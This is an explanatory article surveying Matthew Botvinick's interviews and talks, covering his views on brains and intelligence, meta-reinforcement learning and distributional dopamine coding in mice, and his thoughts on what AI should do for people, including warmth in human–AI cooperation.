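# Matthew Botvinick's interviews and talks on the brain, AI and society

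## Botvinick's public appearances and his view of intelligence

Matthew Botvinick is a cognitive neuroscientist who studies how brains produce thought and behaviour. He spent most of a decade at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, where he led the neuroscience team and later became a senior director of research. He now leads work on AI and the rule of law at the AI company Anthropic. In podcasts, interviews and lectures since 2018, he has moved from discussing what intelligence is and how brains achieve it towards discussing what AI ought to do for people and democracies.

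### From medicine to AI

Botvinick came to brain science through medicine. *Thinking Outside the Brain*, a Carnegie Mellon University profile (Hartle, 2019), describes how, as a teenager, he turned first to the brain section of his biology textbook and found nothing there about attention, memory, personality or awareness. During a psychiatry rotation at Cornell's medical school, he told his adviser that nobody seemed to be doing scientific research on what interested him. The adviser lent him the two volumes of *Parallel Distributed Processing*, a 1980s work by the psychologist Jay McClelland and others. The books were still in their shrink wrap, Botvinick recalled in *Matt Botvinick*, a two-hour Lex Fridman Podcast interview from July 2020. He stayed up all night reading them.

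Their subject was the neural network, a program made of many simple connected units. Each unit combines the signals it receives and passes a signal on. Training sets the strengths of the connections, called weights, so nobody writes the rules by hand. At the time, researchers used these networks mainly to model human thought, an approach called connectionism. Industrial uses and the name "deep learning" came later.

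Botvinick earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2001, alongside a residency in psychiatry, and taught at the University of Pennsylvania until 2007 and then at Princeton. In 2015 he went to DeepMind on sabbatical to catch up with machine learning. "I never left," he told Hartle. The biography accompanying his lecture *AI as a Window on Human Intelligence* gives 2016 as the year he formally joined. He later held a fellowship at Yale Law School. In March 2026, THE Journal's *Anthropic to Study Risks and Economic Effects of Advanced AI* (2026) named him among the founding hires of the Anthropic Institute. His book *AI and Political Freedom* (2026) came out that October.

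### What survives of his appearances

The record is uneven, and for several appearances it is too thin to support any claim about what he thinks.

- 11 December 2018: Brain Inspired's *BI 021 Matt Botvinick* (2018), a podcast conversation of about 80 minutes with the neuroscientist Paul Middlebrooks. The audio survives, with no published transcript. Middlebrooks lists the topics: what AI gains from neuroscience, meta-reinforcement learning (roughly, learning how to learn) and the brain circuit that might carry it out, and how machines might come to model one another's minds.
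- 17 August 2019: DeepMind's *The Podcast* (2019), first episode, in which the mathematician Hannah Fry interviewed Botvinick and four colleagues. The audio and a short set of notes survive. The notes mention that the simplest things for people are often the hardest for machines, without crediting any one speaker.
- 29 October 2019: the Carnegie Mellon profile, with direct quotations. Here Botvinick makes that same point about simple things in his own name, and gives abstract reasoning and an intuitive grasp of physics as examples of what AI still lacked.
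- July 2020: the Lex Fridman Podcast, episode 106, hosted by the AI researcher Lex Fridman. Besides the recording there are two machine-made transcripts, which differ here and there by a word.
- 24 January 2025: Botvinick's *Can AI Save Democracy?* (2025), a seminar at Harvard's Kempner Institute. An abstract and a recording exist.

Botvinick also gave two lectures. He presented *Meta-reinforcement learning in brains and machines* at a workshop of the machine learning conference NIPS in 2017, but the conference site lists only the title. He gave the other, *AI as a Window on Human Intelligence*, at the Simons Foundation in New York, and only an undated abstract survives. The abstract lists him as senior director of research. He was still director of neuroscience research in July 2020, so the lecture probably came later.

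For his account of intelligence, then, the Fridman interview is almost the only source.

### What the brain is for

Fridman opened by asking how much of the brain we understand. Botvinick answered that scientists have made progress at the coarsest and finest levels, but he saw a "yawning gap" between them. At the coarse level, they have a fair idea of which behaviours and computations they need to explain. At the fine level, new instruments let them watch single neurons and even dendrites, the branches on which a neuron receives its signals.

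Botvinick approaches the gap by starting with purpose. Someone who wants to understand the kidney, he said, first asks what it is for. It removes waste from the blood, keeps what the body needs and excretes the rest as urine. What remains is to find out how it does this. On this view, the brain is for producing behaviour. It turns what the senses take in into action, which should be adaptive, meaning suited to the creature's circumstances. Psychology describes the structure of that function and the rest of neuroscience finds the machinery, so Botvinick has grown reluctant to separate the two sciences. He trained as a psychologist, and he likes to say that he has learned much more from psychology than from neuroscience.

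Fridman wondered whether this was a hope or a description, since the two fields might take another two or three hundred years to meet. He added that astronomers had learned a good deal by tracing the planets before they had any physics to explain their motion. Botvinick agreed about astronomy, but his claim was about where the work should end up. He would be disappointed if the work never went beyond psychological description, and recording neurons without a behaviour in mind seemed to him like groping at random.

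The kidney comparison is hard to fault as advice about method, but it is weaker as a claim about the brain. People agree on what a kidney does, and a doctor can measure whether it has done it, whereas "adaptive behaviour" is so broad that two researchers could both accept the phrase and agree on little else. The comparison also fits awkwardly with what first fascinated Botvinick about the brain. He told Fridman that an explanation of how people do arithmetic or play chess would not satisfy him: "I want the whole thing." Speaking as someone with a long interest in art (he has a graduate degree in art history), he found most discussion of AI disappointingly narrow compared with the scope of what people experience at every moment. Even a complete account of inputs and outputs might not explain that experience, and he did not say how the kidney comparison fits with his wish to explain "the whole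 thing."

Botvinick's second comparison is between psychological mechanisms and genes. A psychologist might say that attention selects an object and passes information about it to the system that controls movement, but nobody can take attention out and examine it. As a graduate student, Botvinick worried that such "virtual" mechanisms explained nothing, because the real causes are neurons acting on one another. The history of genetics reassured him. Biologists in the tradition of Gregor Mendel used the concept of a gene to work out dominant and recessive inheritance long before James Watson and Francis Crick described the structure of DNA. For decades the gene was something biologists had invented and assigned causal powers, but it was useful because it gave them a good idea of what kind of physical mechanism to look for.

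The gene shows that a placeholder can be respectable science, but "attention" or "memory retrieval" may not turn out as well. Chemists once explained burning as the release of phlogiston, a substance that did not exist, and they dropped the word after Antoine Lavoisier explained burning as combination with oxygen. Botvinick himself gave a reason for caution later in the interview. He said that brain regions clearly do different jobs, but that the differences between them are graded. Even the primary visual cortex, where information from the eyes first reaches the brain's outer layer, carries signals about what the animal is doing and how much reward is available. If functions are spread out like this, a term like "attention" may have no single physical counterpart. Botvinick expected the brain to fall somewhere between neat modules and an undifferentiated mush, which he thought was unfortunate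 because people find the in-between case confusing.

### The individual and the environment

The interview took place in the first summer of the coronavirus pandemic, when people were replacing the handshake with the elbow bump. Fridman cited this as an example of people converging on an idea without meeting, and asked whether one might see a group of people as a single intelligent organism.

Botvinick accepted a good part of this. He thought it was self-evident that human behaviour arises within communities, and he was open to the argument that some basic aspects of human intelligence make sense only in the context of groups. But he did not attribute intelligence to the community itself. "I stubbornly define it as something that is an aspect of an individual human," he said. In one transcript, he then wonders whether this is "a matter of taste"; the other transcript has "my take" instead.

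Fridman objected that this could be a reductionist's dream, attractive because a single human is easier to study. He suggested that intelligence might arise only among several intelligences, and that a human who grew up alone might never become very intelligent. "I'm with you," Botvinick replied, and went on to discuss the importance of the environment.

There is an answer in that, though it sounds like an evasion. Fridman's objection is about where intelligence comes from, while Botvinick's definition is about what has it. A child needs other speakers to learn a language, but the ability to speak it still belongs to the child. Similarly, a lone human might fail to become intelligent, but that wouldn't make intelligence a property of groups. A group would pose a real problem for the definition if it reliably solved problems none of its members could solve, in a way nobody could predict from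 their abilities. Neither man offered such a case, though Fridman later spoke of the emergent intelligence of a research community that mixes neuroscientists with engineers, and Botvinick agreed without objecting to the phrase. So the definition looks like a decision about what to study first. Botvinick gave no evidence for it, and perhaps he didn't need any after conceding so much about groups.

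Botvinick thinks that anyone trying to understand human intelligence, or to build something like it, should pay as much attention to the structure of the environment as to the structure of the brain or program. In his view, a creature's thinking depends on how its brain's architecture and learning rules interact with the world it lives in. He credited this lesson to his early work with McClelland and Jonathan Cohen, another pioneer of neural network research.

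An old dispute among cognitive scientists over how people form the English past tense illustrates Botvinick's point about the environment, though he described it earlier in the interview to show how rich the early connectionist models were. One camp held that the mind stores a rule, "add -ed", and a list of exceptions. The connectionists looked at large collections of real language and found that the exceptions have patterns of their own. *Sing* becomes *sang* and *ring* becomes *rang*, yet *bring* becomes *brought*. They called the system quasi-regular, and proposed to train a network on the verbs and see how it came to represent them. Much of the structure that such a network learns was in the language before training began.

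Fridman added a case from reinforcement learning, in which a person, animal or program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. A program that learns in a simulated world can learn only as much as the simulation contains. When DeepMind trained systems to play games against themselves, the opponent became the environment. This suggests that Botvinick can keep his individualism by treating other people as part of the world that each person learns from.

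Two years later he co-authored *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (Zador, Richards and colleagues, 2022), a proposal in a similar spirit that called for an "embodied Turing test". Alan Turing's original test measures whether a machine can pass for a person in written conversation. The embodied version measures whether an artificial animal can deal with the physical world as skilfully as a living one. A manifesto with 27 authors is weak evidence of what any one of them believes, and the success of language models since then counts against the idea that a program needs a body before it can acquire broad abilities. That success does not count against Botvinick's looser claim of 2020, because human writing is also an environment, and an exceptionally structured one.

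### Habit and control

Botvinick said he specialises in the prefrontal cortex. He first defined it by location, which he called "the coward's way out", as the part of the brain's outer layer in front of the areas that control movement. Its function took much longer to establish. Neuropsychologists learned what a number of brain regions do by studying the many soldiers who came home from the First World War with brain injuries, but damage at the very front produced no deficit that they could easily name. The Russian neuropsychologist Alexander Luria was one of the few who began to see a pattern. His patients had trouble whenever a situation required them to override a habit or change course.

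Later researchers sharpened this into a distinction between automatic and controlled behaviour or, in other work, between habitual and goal-directed behaviour. A learner driver has to concentrate on every movement. With practice, other pathways in the brain gradually take over the routine, freeing the driver's attention. The prefrontal cortex matters when the routine is wrong. For example, shaking an offered hand is a habit, but in 2020 people had to keep in mind that the situation was unusual and offer an elbow instead. Botvinick used the same gesture to explain the kind of test that Luria devised. The examiner asks the patient to respond to an outstretched hand with an elbow. Someone with damage to the front of the brain may well understand the instruction but still shakes the hand.

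He compared this flexibility to that of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can imitate any other machine. People have limited capacity and are not Turing machines, but he suspected that they are a little like them, because some basic mechanism in the brain lets them run new "software" and behave in ways unlike anything they have done before. In 2020 he thought AI systems lacked this readiness to change course when the context called for it. That was a fair description then, but it doesn't fit current models, which switch between translation, programming and arithmetic when given written instructions.

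Whether other animals have this flexibility is a practical question for Botvinick, because the best new tools for recording and altering brain activity work in mice and fruit flies but are not fully available for monkeys, let alone people. He said he had often had the same conversation with mouse researchers. He would mention that mice take a very long time to learn a task people find trivial, and conclude that they lack the flexibility he wants to explain. The researcher would reply that the task used stimuli and movements unnatural to a mouse, and that the same logical problem in a more familiar form might give a different result. Botvinick left the matter open. The reply applies his own principle about the environment to his argument, since an animal's performance on a test of flexibility also depends on how well the test suits it.

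### Whether firing rates are enough

Much of the comparison between brains and neural networks depends on how neurons signal to each other. In the textbook account Botvinick gave Fridman, chemicals called neurotransmitters bind to a neuron's receptors and change its voltage. If the voltage changes enough, the neuron fires a spike, a brief electrical pulse. The spike travels down the axon, the cell's output fibre, and triggers the release of neurotransmitter onto other cells.

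Artificial networks leave out individual spikes. Each unit has a single number, its activity, which Botvinick treats as broadly analogous to a neuron's firing rate, the number of spikes divided by the length of time in which they are counted. This simplification discards the timing of the spikes. A neuron that fires ten spikes evenly over a second has the same rate over that second as one that fires all ten in the first tenth of a second. If the next cell responds differently to the two patterns, the rate does not capture the signal that passed between the cells.

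Botvinick called himself old-fashioned for thinking the approximation reasonable, though he also described it as the mainstream view, and he raised difficulties with it himself. Some studies suggest that the precise timing of spikes matters. Others suggest that the dendrites of a single neuron perform rich computations with no equivalent in artificial networks; if so, one neuron may do the work of many artificial units. He had taken part in research suggesting that populations of neurons may communicate through voltage fluctuations too small to produce a spike. He answered "Oh, heck yes" when Fridman asked whether the whole picture could be completely wrong.

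Botvinick keeps the picture anyway because of its track record. Since the 1980s, researchers have trained networks on the same tasks they gave to rats, monkeys or people, and compared the units deep inside the network with neurons deep inside the brain. He said the two have repeatedly looked "hauntingly similar", and he called the circumstantial evidence overwhelming.

If the activity of a network's units matches the firing rates of neurons, that is good evidence that firing rates carry much of what matters for the task and that a model built from them is useful. This is sufficient for Botvinick to call the networks reasonable models, but it does not support the stronger statement that the rate is "enough to capture what neurons are doing". A researcher who compares a unit's activity with a neuron's firing rate has already discarded the timing of the neuron's spikes, so the match cannot show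 that timing is unimportant. Timing is important in hearing, because the brain locates a sound using differences of less than a thousandth of a second between its arrival at one ear and at the other.

Botvinick's own account of intelligence also raises a difficulty. If the environment shapes thinking as much as the brain does, two quite different mechanisms trained on the same task should come to resemble each other because the task is the same. The resemblance would then be better evidence about the task than about how neurons communicate. A more direct test would be to alter the timing of an animal's spikes while keeping their rate constant, and see whether its behaviour changed.

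## How AI and brain research inform each other

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020, Botvinick described a "virtuous circle" in which AI and neuroscience exchange ideas, with each field leading at different times. He thought AI was ahead at that point. It had produced a burst of new methods, and neuroscientists could ask whether the brain did anything similar. Their own ways of studying behaviour came from an older cognitive psychology, which had little to offer on large, complex environments. He expected neuroscience to take the lead before long, "pelting AI researchers with insights".

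He also thought that using ideas from AI to study the brain helps AI researchers. If the brain turns out to use a technique his group has been trying in AI, that gives him confidence that the technique is a good idea, will scale to rich, complex tasks and will work well alongside other mechanisms.

The inference that a technique will scale because the brain uses it is only partly sound. Any technique the brain uses must be compatible with its other mechanisms and with handling a rich environment. This is some evidence that the technique will scale, because many methods that do well on a small problem fail on a large one. But the technique might contribute little to the brain's success, or it might suit constraints that computers don't have, such as running on about 20 watts with neurons that rarely fire more than a few hundred times a second.

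The evidence also has a selection problem because, by Botvinick's account, much of his group's work took ideas that had already emerged in AI and looked for them in the brain. If researchers look only for methods that already work in AI, every match will be a method that works, so the matches can't show that brain evidence helps predict which methods will succeed. Testing that would require sorting a batch of promising methods by whether the brain uses them, then comparing how well the two groups scaled. Botvinick offered no such comparison, but he described two cases in detail.

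### Learning with frozen weights

The first case is meta-learning, or learning to learn, in which a slow learning process produces a second, faster one. Botvinick's example was that a third foreign language is easier to learn than the first because the learner already knows what to expect, such as verbs to conjugate.

Botvinick's group came across a form of meta-learning that nobody had designed. They were using reinforcement learning to train a recurrent neural network, which has a memory because its looped connections sustain recent activity. To explain what happened, Botvinick described a box with two buttons. Each button releases an M&M with some probability, and the player has to find the better one by trying them. The player then gets a new box with different odds.

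Suppose the left button gives a sweet 25% of the time and the right button 75%. Over 100 presses, someone who chooses at random can expect 50 sweets, while someone who knows the odds would always press right and can expect 75. Each press on the left yields half a sweet less on average than a press on the right, but a player has to use some presses to find that out.

During training, a standard algorithm adjusts the network's weights in small steps across thousands of boxes. The researchers then freeze the weights and present a new box. At each step, the network receives its last press and the resulting reward as inputs. If it pressed left and got nothing, those inputs change the activity circulating in its loops, which makes it more likely to press right. After enough presses, the activity encodes a running estimate of which button gives more reward. With its weights still fixed, the network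 goes from trying both buttons to pressing the better one.

In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a network of 48 units on 20,000 boxes, with 100 presses on each, and tested it on 300 new ones. They used half of the new boxes to pick the best five of 100 training configurations and reported the average result on the other half. The network lost less reward than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard hand-designed methods, but more than the Gittins index, which gives the best possible play. Without the reward input, the network performed at chance.

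The networks learned different strategies depending on the boxes they were trained on. In one version, the two buttons' odds always added up to 100%, so if the left button was bad, the right one was good. Networks trained on these boxes used this link and came close to the Gittins calculation, but the same training made them perform worse on boxes with unrelated odds.

Another game had eleven buttons and allowed five presses. One of the first ten buttons gave a reward of 5, and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh never gave more than 1, but the exact amount revealed which button gave 5. Searching the ten buttons one at a time earns 11 in total on average, while pressing the eleventh first and then the best button four times earns 20.55. The trained network pressed the eleventh button first, giving up reward on that press to learn which button was best.

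### From the network to the prefrontal cortex

Several people on the project were neuroscientists, and Botvinick said the result looked familiar. In the standard theory of reward learning, the chemical dopamine carries a signal that changes the strength of synapses, the connections between neurons. But neurons in the prefrontal cortex also track recent choices, recent rewards and the current value of each option, which looks like a second complete learning system.

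Wang and Kurth-Nelson (2018) proposed in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* that, over a long series of tasks, dopamine shapes the connections of the prefrontal network until the network can handle a new task through its activity, without further changes to its synapses. They tested the idea by simulating six groups of earlier findings, keeping the simulated network's weights frozen during testing.

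One of these findings came from monkeys that saw two targets, only one of which gave juice. The targets swapped roles from time to time. Once a monkey had discovered that one target had changed, its dopamine response to the other changed too, before it had any new experience of that target. The network's error signal changed in the same way, because the network had learned in training that the two targets swap together.

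The network also behaved like a planner. If someone takes the bus to the beach, gets diverted to the market and finds a bargain there, simple trial and error favours the beach bus next time because that choice came before the reward, while a planner would take the market bus. People and rats usually choose like planners in laboratory versions of this problem. The network did too, although a simple trial-and-error algorithm had trained it.

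These simulations reproduced results that neuroscientists already had, and Wang and Kurth-Nelson aimed to match the general pattern of each, not the exact numbers. New experiments are a harder test of the theory. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023), a review, describes one by Hattori and colleagues from the same year, which used a task in which the rewarded choice kept reversing. The review reports that learning from one session to the next relied on synaptic change in the orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the prefrontal cortex, while learning within a session relied on circulating activity there. The theory requires this division. It also requires dopamine to drive the slow training, which Wang and Kurth-Nelson proposed testing separately by disrupting dopamine signals early in training. This should interfere with the emergence of planning.

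### Whether the effect is unavoidable

Botvinick told Fridman that this kind of meta-learning needs only three conditions. The system must have a memory, reinforcement learning must shape how the memory works, and training must cover a series of related tasks. He thought everyday life plainly meets the last condition, since people never repeat the previous day exactly but everything they do resembles something they did before. When all three hold, he said, "you can't stop it". The idea appealed to him because nobody has to engineer the second learning process, so he saw no limit on how abstract it could become.

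This claim is too strong as a guarantee. One of the six simulations copied a 1940s experiment by the psychologist Harry Harlow, who gave monkeys pairs of unfamiliar objects, one of which hid food. After enough pairs, the monkeys needed only one try with a new pair to learn which object hid the food. The simulation used pictures instead of objects, and only 14 of Wang and Kurth-Nelson's 50 networks reached top performance. In the 2016 version, 43% of training runs did so with the better of two network designs and 26% with the other. The networks that fell short had the same kind of memory, training and tasks as the ones that succeeded. *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes the missing qualification that the learned procedure mimics the best possible one if training has converged on its optimum.

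The network performed at chance without the reward input, which suggests that information about recent rewards must also reach both the network, while it performs the task, and the algorithm that adjusts its weights.

However, Botvinick's second condition may be stricter than necessary. He described an earlier paper he had worked on, about a network with a different kind of memory, as "the same exact story", with reinforcement learning shaping the memory. But Wang and colleagues list that paper, Santoro and colleagues' *Meta-Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks* (2016), among studies that trained networks on the correct answers instead of rewards. The effect therefore does not depend on reward, and Botvinick's slip understated his case.

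### Two ways to expect 50

The second case concerns the reward prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. A learner should raise its prediction when it gets more than it expected and lower it when it gets less. In the 1990s, researchers noticed that dopamine neurons fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse, which suggested that they signal this error. In the standard theory, the prediction is a single number, the average reward.

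A system that stores only an average prediction of reward cannot distinguish a sure 50 points from an even chance of 0 or 100. After each reward r, the prediction V changes by a × (r − V), where a is the learning rate, and it settles where the upward and downward changes balance. With the sure reward, V settles at 50. With the gamble, it settles where ½ × a × (100 − V) = ½ × a × V, which also gives 50.

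Distributional reinforcement learning uses many units, each with two learning rates: a+ for good surprises and a− for bad ones. The sure reward still brings every unit to 50, because any prediction below 50 rises and any prediction above it falls. For the gamble, the pushes balance when:

½ × a+ × (100 − V) = ½ × a− × V

V = 100 · a+/(a+ + a−)

| Unit | a+ | a− | Sure 50 | 0 or 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
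| Pessimistic | 0.01 | 0.03 | 50 | 25 |
| Neutral | 0.02 | 0.02 | 50 | 50 |
| Optimistic | 0.03 | 0.01 | 50 | 75 |

When the optimistic unit predicts 75, a win raises its prediction by 0.03 × 25 = 0.75 and a loss lowers it by 0.01 × 75 = 0.75, so the prediction stays the same on average. Across many units, the predictions are the same for the sure reward but spread out for the gamble, and the pattern of the spread describes the possible rewards.

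Botvinick said that AI researchers first tried distributional learning to see what would happen, and asked why it worked only after it had succeeded. One reason is that it distinguishes between situations with the same average, which a network trained on averages tends to represent in the same way. This helps if a later task depends on the difference.

### The mouse recordings

Will Dabney, who had helped develop the method at DeepMind, asked Zeb Kurth-Nelson, a neuroscientist in Botvinick's group, whether dopamine might work like this. They brought in Botvinick, and the three approached Naoshige Uchida, whose Harvard laboratory had recorded dopamine neurons in mice.

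Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, re-analysed those recordings. In one task, mice received one of seven amounts of water, from 0.1 to 20 microlitres, chosen at random. For each of 40 neurons, the researchers estimated a reversal point, the amount at which firing neither rose nor fell. This corresponds to V in the calculation above. On the standard theory, all the neurons should share one reversal point, but some reversed between the two smallest amounts and others between the two largest. A 5-microlitre drop significantly raised firing in 13 neurons and lowered it in 10.

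The researchers then measured how steeply each neuron's firing rose for rewards above its reversal point and fell for rewards below it. These slopes correspond to a+ and a−. Neurons with a larger a+/(a+ + a−) had higher reversal points, as the formula predicts. The researchers combined the slopes and reversal points across neurons to reconstruct a close match to the range of rewards the mice had experienced.

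In another task, smells signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of water. Of 31 neurons, ten had significantly optimistic responses to the 50% smell and nine had significantly pessimistic ones. Chance alone would produce about three such neurons in total.

The samples were small, with six mice in the first task and five in the second. The researchers also recorded most of the neurons in separate sessions, so the differences between neurons might have arisen because a mouse expected more on some days than on others. Dabney and colleagues checked this and found no link between how much the mice licked in anticipation and a neuron's optimism. Optimistic and pessimistic neurons also appeared together in individual animals.

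### Whether it replicated

"I hope that replicates," Botvinick told Fridman, and said several laboratories were already running follow-up experiments. The core idea has held up well since, although much of the support comes from Uchida's laboratory, which made the original recordings.

That laboratory's main follow-up is *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning* (Lowet, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). The experiment resembled the comparison between a sure 50 and a gamble. Two smells signalled to mice that they would get 4 microlitres of water, and two others signalled an even chance of 2 or 6. The mice licked equally in anticipation of both kinds of reward. Lowet and colleagues recorded almost 14,000 neurons in the striatum, the main target of dopamine neurons, and found that the overall pattern of activity distinguished the sure reward from the variable one. The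 distinction carried over from one pair of sure and variable smells to the other, so it was not just a response to particular odours.

They also destroyed dopamine inputs to the striatum. The striatum still coded the average reward, but its coding of the range of rewards became disorganised. This result goes beyond the 2020 study, which showed only that dopamine activity had the right pattern. The experiment did not directly repeat that study, though, because they mainly examined the neurons that receive dopamine. Few of those neurons individually tracked how variable the reward was, and the information was mainly in the combined activity of the population.

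Two other sets of neurons provide further evidence. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* describes the same link between asymmetry and optimism in single neurons in the primate anterior cingulate cortex. These neurons also differed consistently in how fast they learned from good and bad surprises. Matias and her co-authors found that dopamine neurons with broad connections to the striatum varied as distributional learning predicts, as reported in the 2025 conference abstract *Broadly-projecting mesolimbic dopamine neurons implement a distributional critic across the striatum*. They also found dopamine signals that responded differently across regions to unpleasant puffs of air, so prediction error does not fully explain them.

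The interpretation of the 2020 data is still open to dispute. Lowet and colleagues acknowledge rival explanations, including some in which the brain does not store a range of possible rewards at all. Critics have also questioned the older theory that dopamine signals prediction errors. In a news report, *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* (Mesa, 2026), Uchida's team describe a circuit that could compute the error. Stimulating certain striatal neurons in mice produced a burst of dopamine activity followed by delayed inhibition, which in effect subtracts what has just happened from what is happening now. Vijay Namboodiri has proposed instead that dopamine signals whether a meaningful event is causally related to a recent one, and he told Mesa that the new results do not totally rule this out.

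Neuroscience gained more from this exchange than AI did. Earlier researchers had seen the differences between dopamine neurons and often put them down to measurement error, and the idea from AI gave neuroscientists a reason to look again. In *Dopamine and temporal difference learning*, Dabney and Kurth-Nelson (2020) wrote that the discovery "validates" distributional reinforcement learning. But the method had already improved scores on a standard set of 57 Atari games, and for anyone choosing an algorithm in 2020, those scores were better evidence than the results from mice.

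### Flexibility since 2020

Near the end of the interview, Botvinick called flexibility a central challenge for AI. People switch easily between tasks, and they learn new ones quickly because they see what a new task shares with old ones. He said AI systems "just blatantly do not have" this flexibility. He disagreed with critics who concluded that deep learning was the wrong approach. He expected researchers to turn to abstraction and to cognitive control, the ability to switch tasks and put together new behaviour instead of following a habit.

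His confidence in deep learning proved justified sooner than the conversation suggested. In May 2020, weeks before the interview appeared, Brown and colleagues at OpenAI published *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, about the language model GPT-3. A user could put a few examples of a task in the prompt, such as English words with their French translations, and the model would often continue the pattern correctly without any change to its weights.

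This closely resembles the experiment with the boxes. A slow process sets the weights during training, and the model then handles a new task through its activity alone. GPT-3 has no recurrent loops and uses the whole prompt as its memory. It also learned by predicting the next word of existing text, where the correct answer is always available, rather than by collecting rewards. Memory and a great variety of related tasks were enough to produce this ability, as the 2016 work that trained on correct answers had already suggested.

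Current models have most of the flexibility that Botvinick found missing, but what they learn from a prompt doesn't last as long as what a person learns. It is lost when the conversation ends unless the surrounding software saves it or developers train the model again. The network used in the box experiments also lost what it had learned about each box, because the researchers reset its activity before the next one.

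### Neuroscience at DeepMind

Botvinick was right about deep learning, but the progress came more from scale than from the study of cognitive control. In Middlebrooks (2024), *Kim Stachenfeld on the dance between neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, Stachenfeld, a neuroscientist at Google DeepMind and Columbia University, said machine learning had gone into "scale-up mode". Researchers had shown that models improve predictably with more data and computing power, and that some abilities appear only in larger models. Companies therefore have a reliable way to improve their models by spending money, and less reason to search other sciences for new methods.

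Stachenfeld said DeepMind's neuroscientists had "largely been pivoting". Her recent work included predicting turbulent flows and helping to design bridges and aeroplanes. Part of Botvinick's group had already turned to experiments on people and AI together by 2020. Middlebrooks asked whether DeepMind had failed in its original mission of using knowledge of the brain to build better AI. Stachenfeld answered that the mission had been to solve intelligence, with neuroscience as one promising direction among several.

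She also described a looser kind of influence. Botvinick used to call the team's members "bilingual" because they published in both fields, and some of their best work had little to do with the brain. One example was simulating physical systems with graph neural networks, which represent objects and the connections between them. Botvinick had similarly told Fridman that every discipline has its blind spots and that people with different training "get each other unstuck". That is a good argument for hiring neuroscientists, but the claim is weaker and harder to check than the one about brain evidence and scaling.

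According to Stachenfeld, the insights Botvinick expected from neuroscience had not changed the direction of AI by 2024. Neuroscience was still gaining ideas and tools from AI. Neuroscientists were using neural networks as models of the brain and to find patterns in recordings and behaviour too complicated to read by eye. Stachenfeld said the pendulum had swung towards engineering, and that the metaphor appealed because it makes neuroscience sound as if it is coming back.

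## What AI should do for people

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2020, Botvinick said that part of his group had turned to experiments on people and AI because he had spent several years asking himself what AI research was for. He concluded that it should make the world a better place, and he was "pretty sure" that this meant making life better for humans.

Botvinick called that task "rather horrendously complicated", especially because AI systems learn from experience and do not simply run as programmed. To improve people's lives, developers need to know what people want, which is hard to find out. Suppose a robot could play Beethoven's sonatas with more sensitivity than any human pianist. Better engineering can't settle whether people would want to go to its concert, because that depends on human preferences and culture.

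Even if engineers knew what AI should do for people, Botvinick doubted that it was their place to build it in. He thought AI systems should find out what people want by interacting with a wider population. But those people will disagree, and a single system may have to serve them all. Developers then face problems from economics, politics and social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences into one decision. Botvinick therefore thought AI research leads back to the question "what's the good life and who gets to decide?" He found this refreshing, and hoped that responsible AI research might bring about "a kind of cultural renewal".

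Most of this is hard to dispute, but engineers cannot hand the decision over completely. Someone has to choose whose preferences the system learns from, what counts as evidence of a preference and how to combine conflicting preferences, and each choice favours some people over others.

### What going right would look like

Botvinick repeatedly called AI safety "hugely important". He agreed that researchers should spend a lot of time on what can go wrong, and noted that many people at DeepMind and elsewhere already did. But he thought it was less obvious that they also needed to work out what success would look like. Some benefits were already clear, such as predicting how proteins fold. For future systems able to do whatever they want, he said, "we should start thinking about what do we want them to want". He did not say how researchers should divide their time between the two tasks, which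 overlap because developers need some idea of a good goal to recognise a harmful one.

He also offered an alternative to stories about robot overlords. In stories about people, such as the Buddha, learning more about human life usually makes someone wiser and kinder. Botvinick asked why nobody imagines AI systems developing the same way, though he did not expect it to happen without "setting things up very carefully".

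Understanding people is as useful for cheating them as for helping them, and a good con artist knows exactly what his victims hope for. In the traditional story, the Buddha went looking for wisdom because old age, sickness and death troubled him, so his concern came before his insight. An AI system would need a similar concern before greater knowledge could make it kinder.

Botvinick's other example was the film *WALL-E*, in which machines do everything for people. He called this "dystopian in a totally different way". People want help with some things, but they also get satisfaction from accomplishing things themselves.

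This makes preferences even harder to learn. Someone might gladly let a machine do the shopping, then cook, then plan each day, and still dislike the life that results. A system that learned only from those separate choices would rate its help as successful. Botvinick said that AI should help people without deception or manipulation and with as much human autonomy as possible, but he did not explain how a system could tell which tasks people would rather keep.

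### The ultimate Turing test

At the end of the interview, Fridman asked whether people would ever build an AI that they could love and that would love them back. In answer, Botvinick cited Susan Fiske, a social psychologist at Princeton, whose research shows that people judge one another on ability and warmth, and most admire those who have both. AI researchers had concentrated on ability, such as playing the board game Go better than any human. Botvinick asked what it would mean for an AI to be warm.

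Botvinick thought that a cute face with big ears might help a system seem warm, but that warmth had more to do with behaviour. His "ultimate Turing test" was whether a system could show care that didn't feel simulated or deceptive, so that people were comfortable calling it "a good guy". He thought it was hopeless to design such behaviour by hand. But people learn from one another how to show they care, and a system that started in the right direction might learn this too.

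Researchers at DeepMind and Princeton tested how much warmth matters by having 501 people play a game called Coins with AI partners (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022, *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*). Botvinick had written a 2021 paper on human–AI collaboration with Kevin McKee, and all three researchers thanked him for feedback in their follow-up, *Humans perceive warmth and competence in artificial intelligence* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2023). He did not co-write the 2022 paper, however, and nothing published shows that it came from his group.

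In the basic version of Coins, two players of different colours move around a small room collecting coins. A player earns 1 point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points. The researchers trained some AI partners to maximise only their own score and others to give weight to the other player's score as well. They also made half the partners clumsy by interfering with their moves.

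After each round, participants rated their partner's warmth and competence. In the third experiment, 301 people played one round and then chose whether to play the next with the same partner or alone. Their impressions predicted this choice better than their scores did. Each one-unit increase in perceived warmth roughly doubled the odds that they would keep the partner, while perceived competence made no significant difference.

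In the first two experiments, participants tended to prefer partners who seemed less competent, which McKee and colleagues had not expected. This may be partly because a skilful selfish partner does more damage than a clumsy one. Participants did prefer the clumsy selfish partner to the skilful selfish one.

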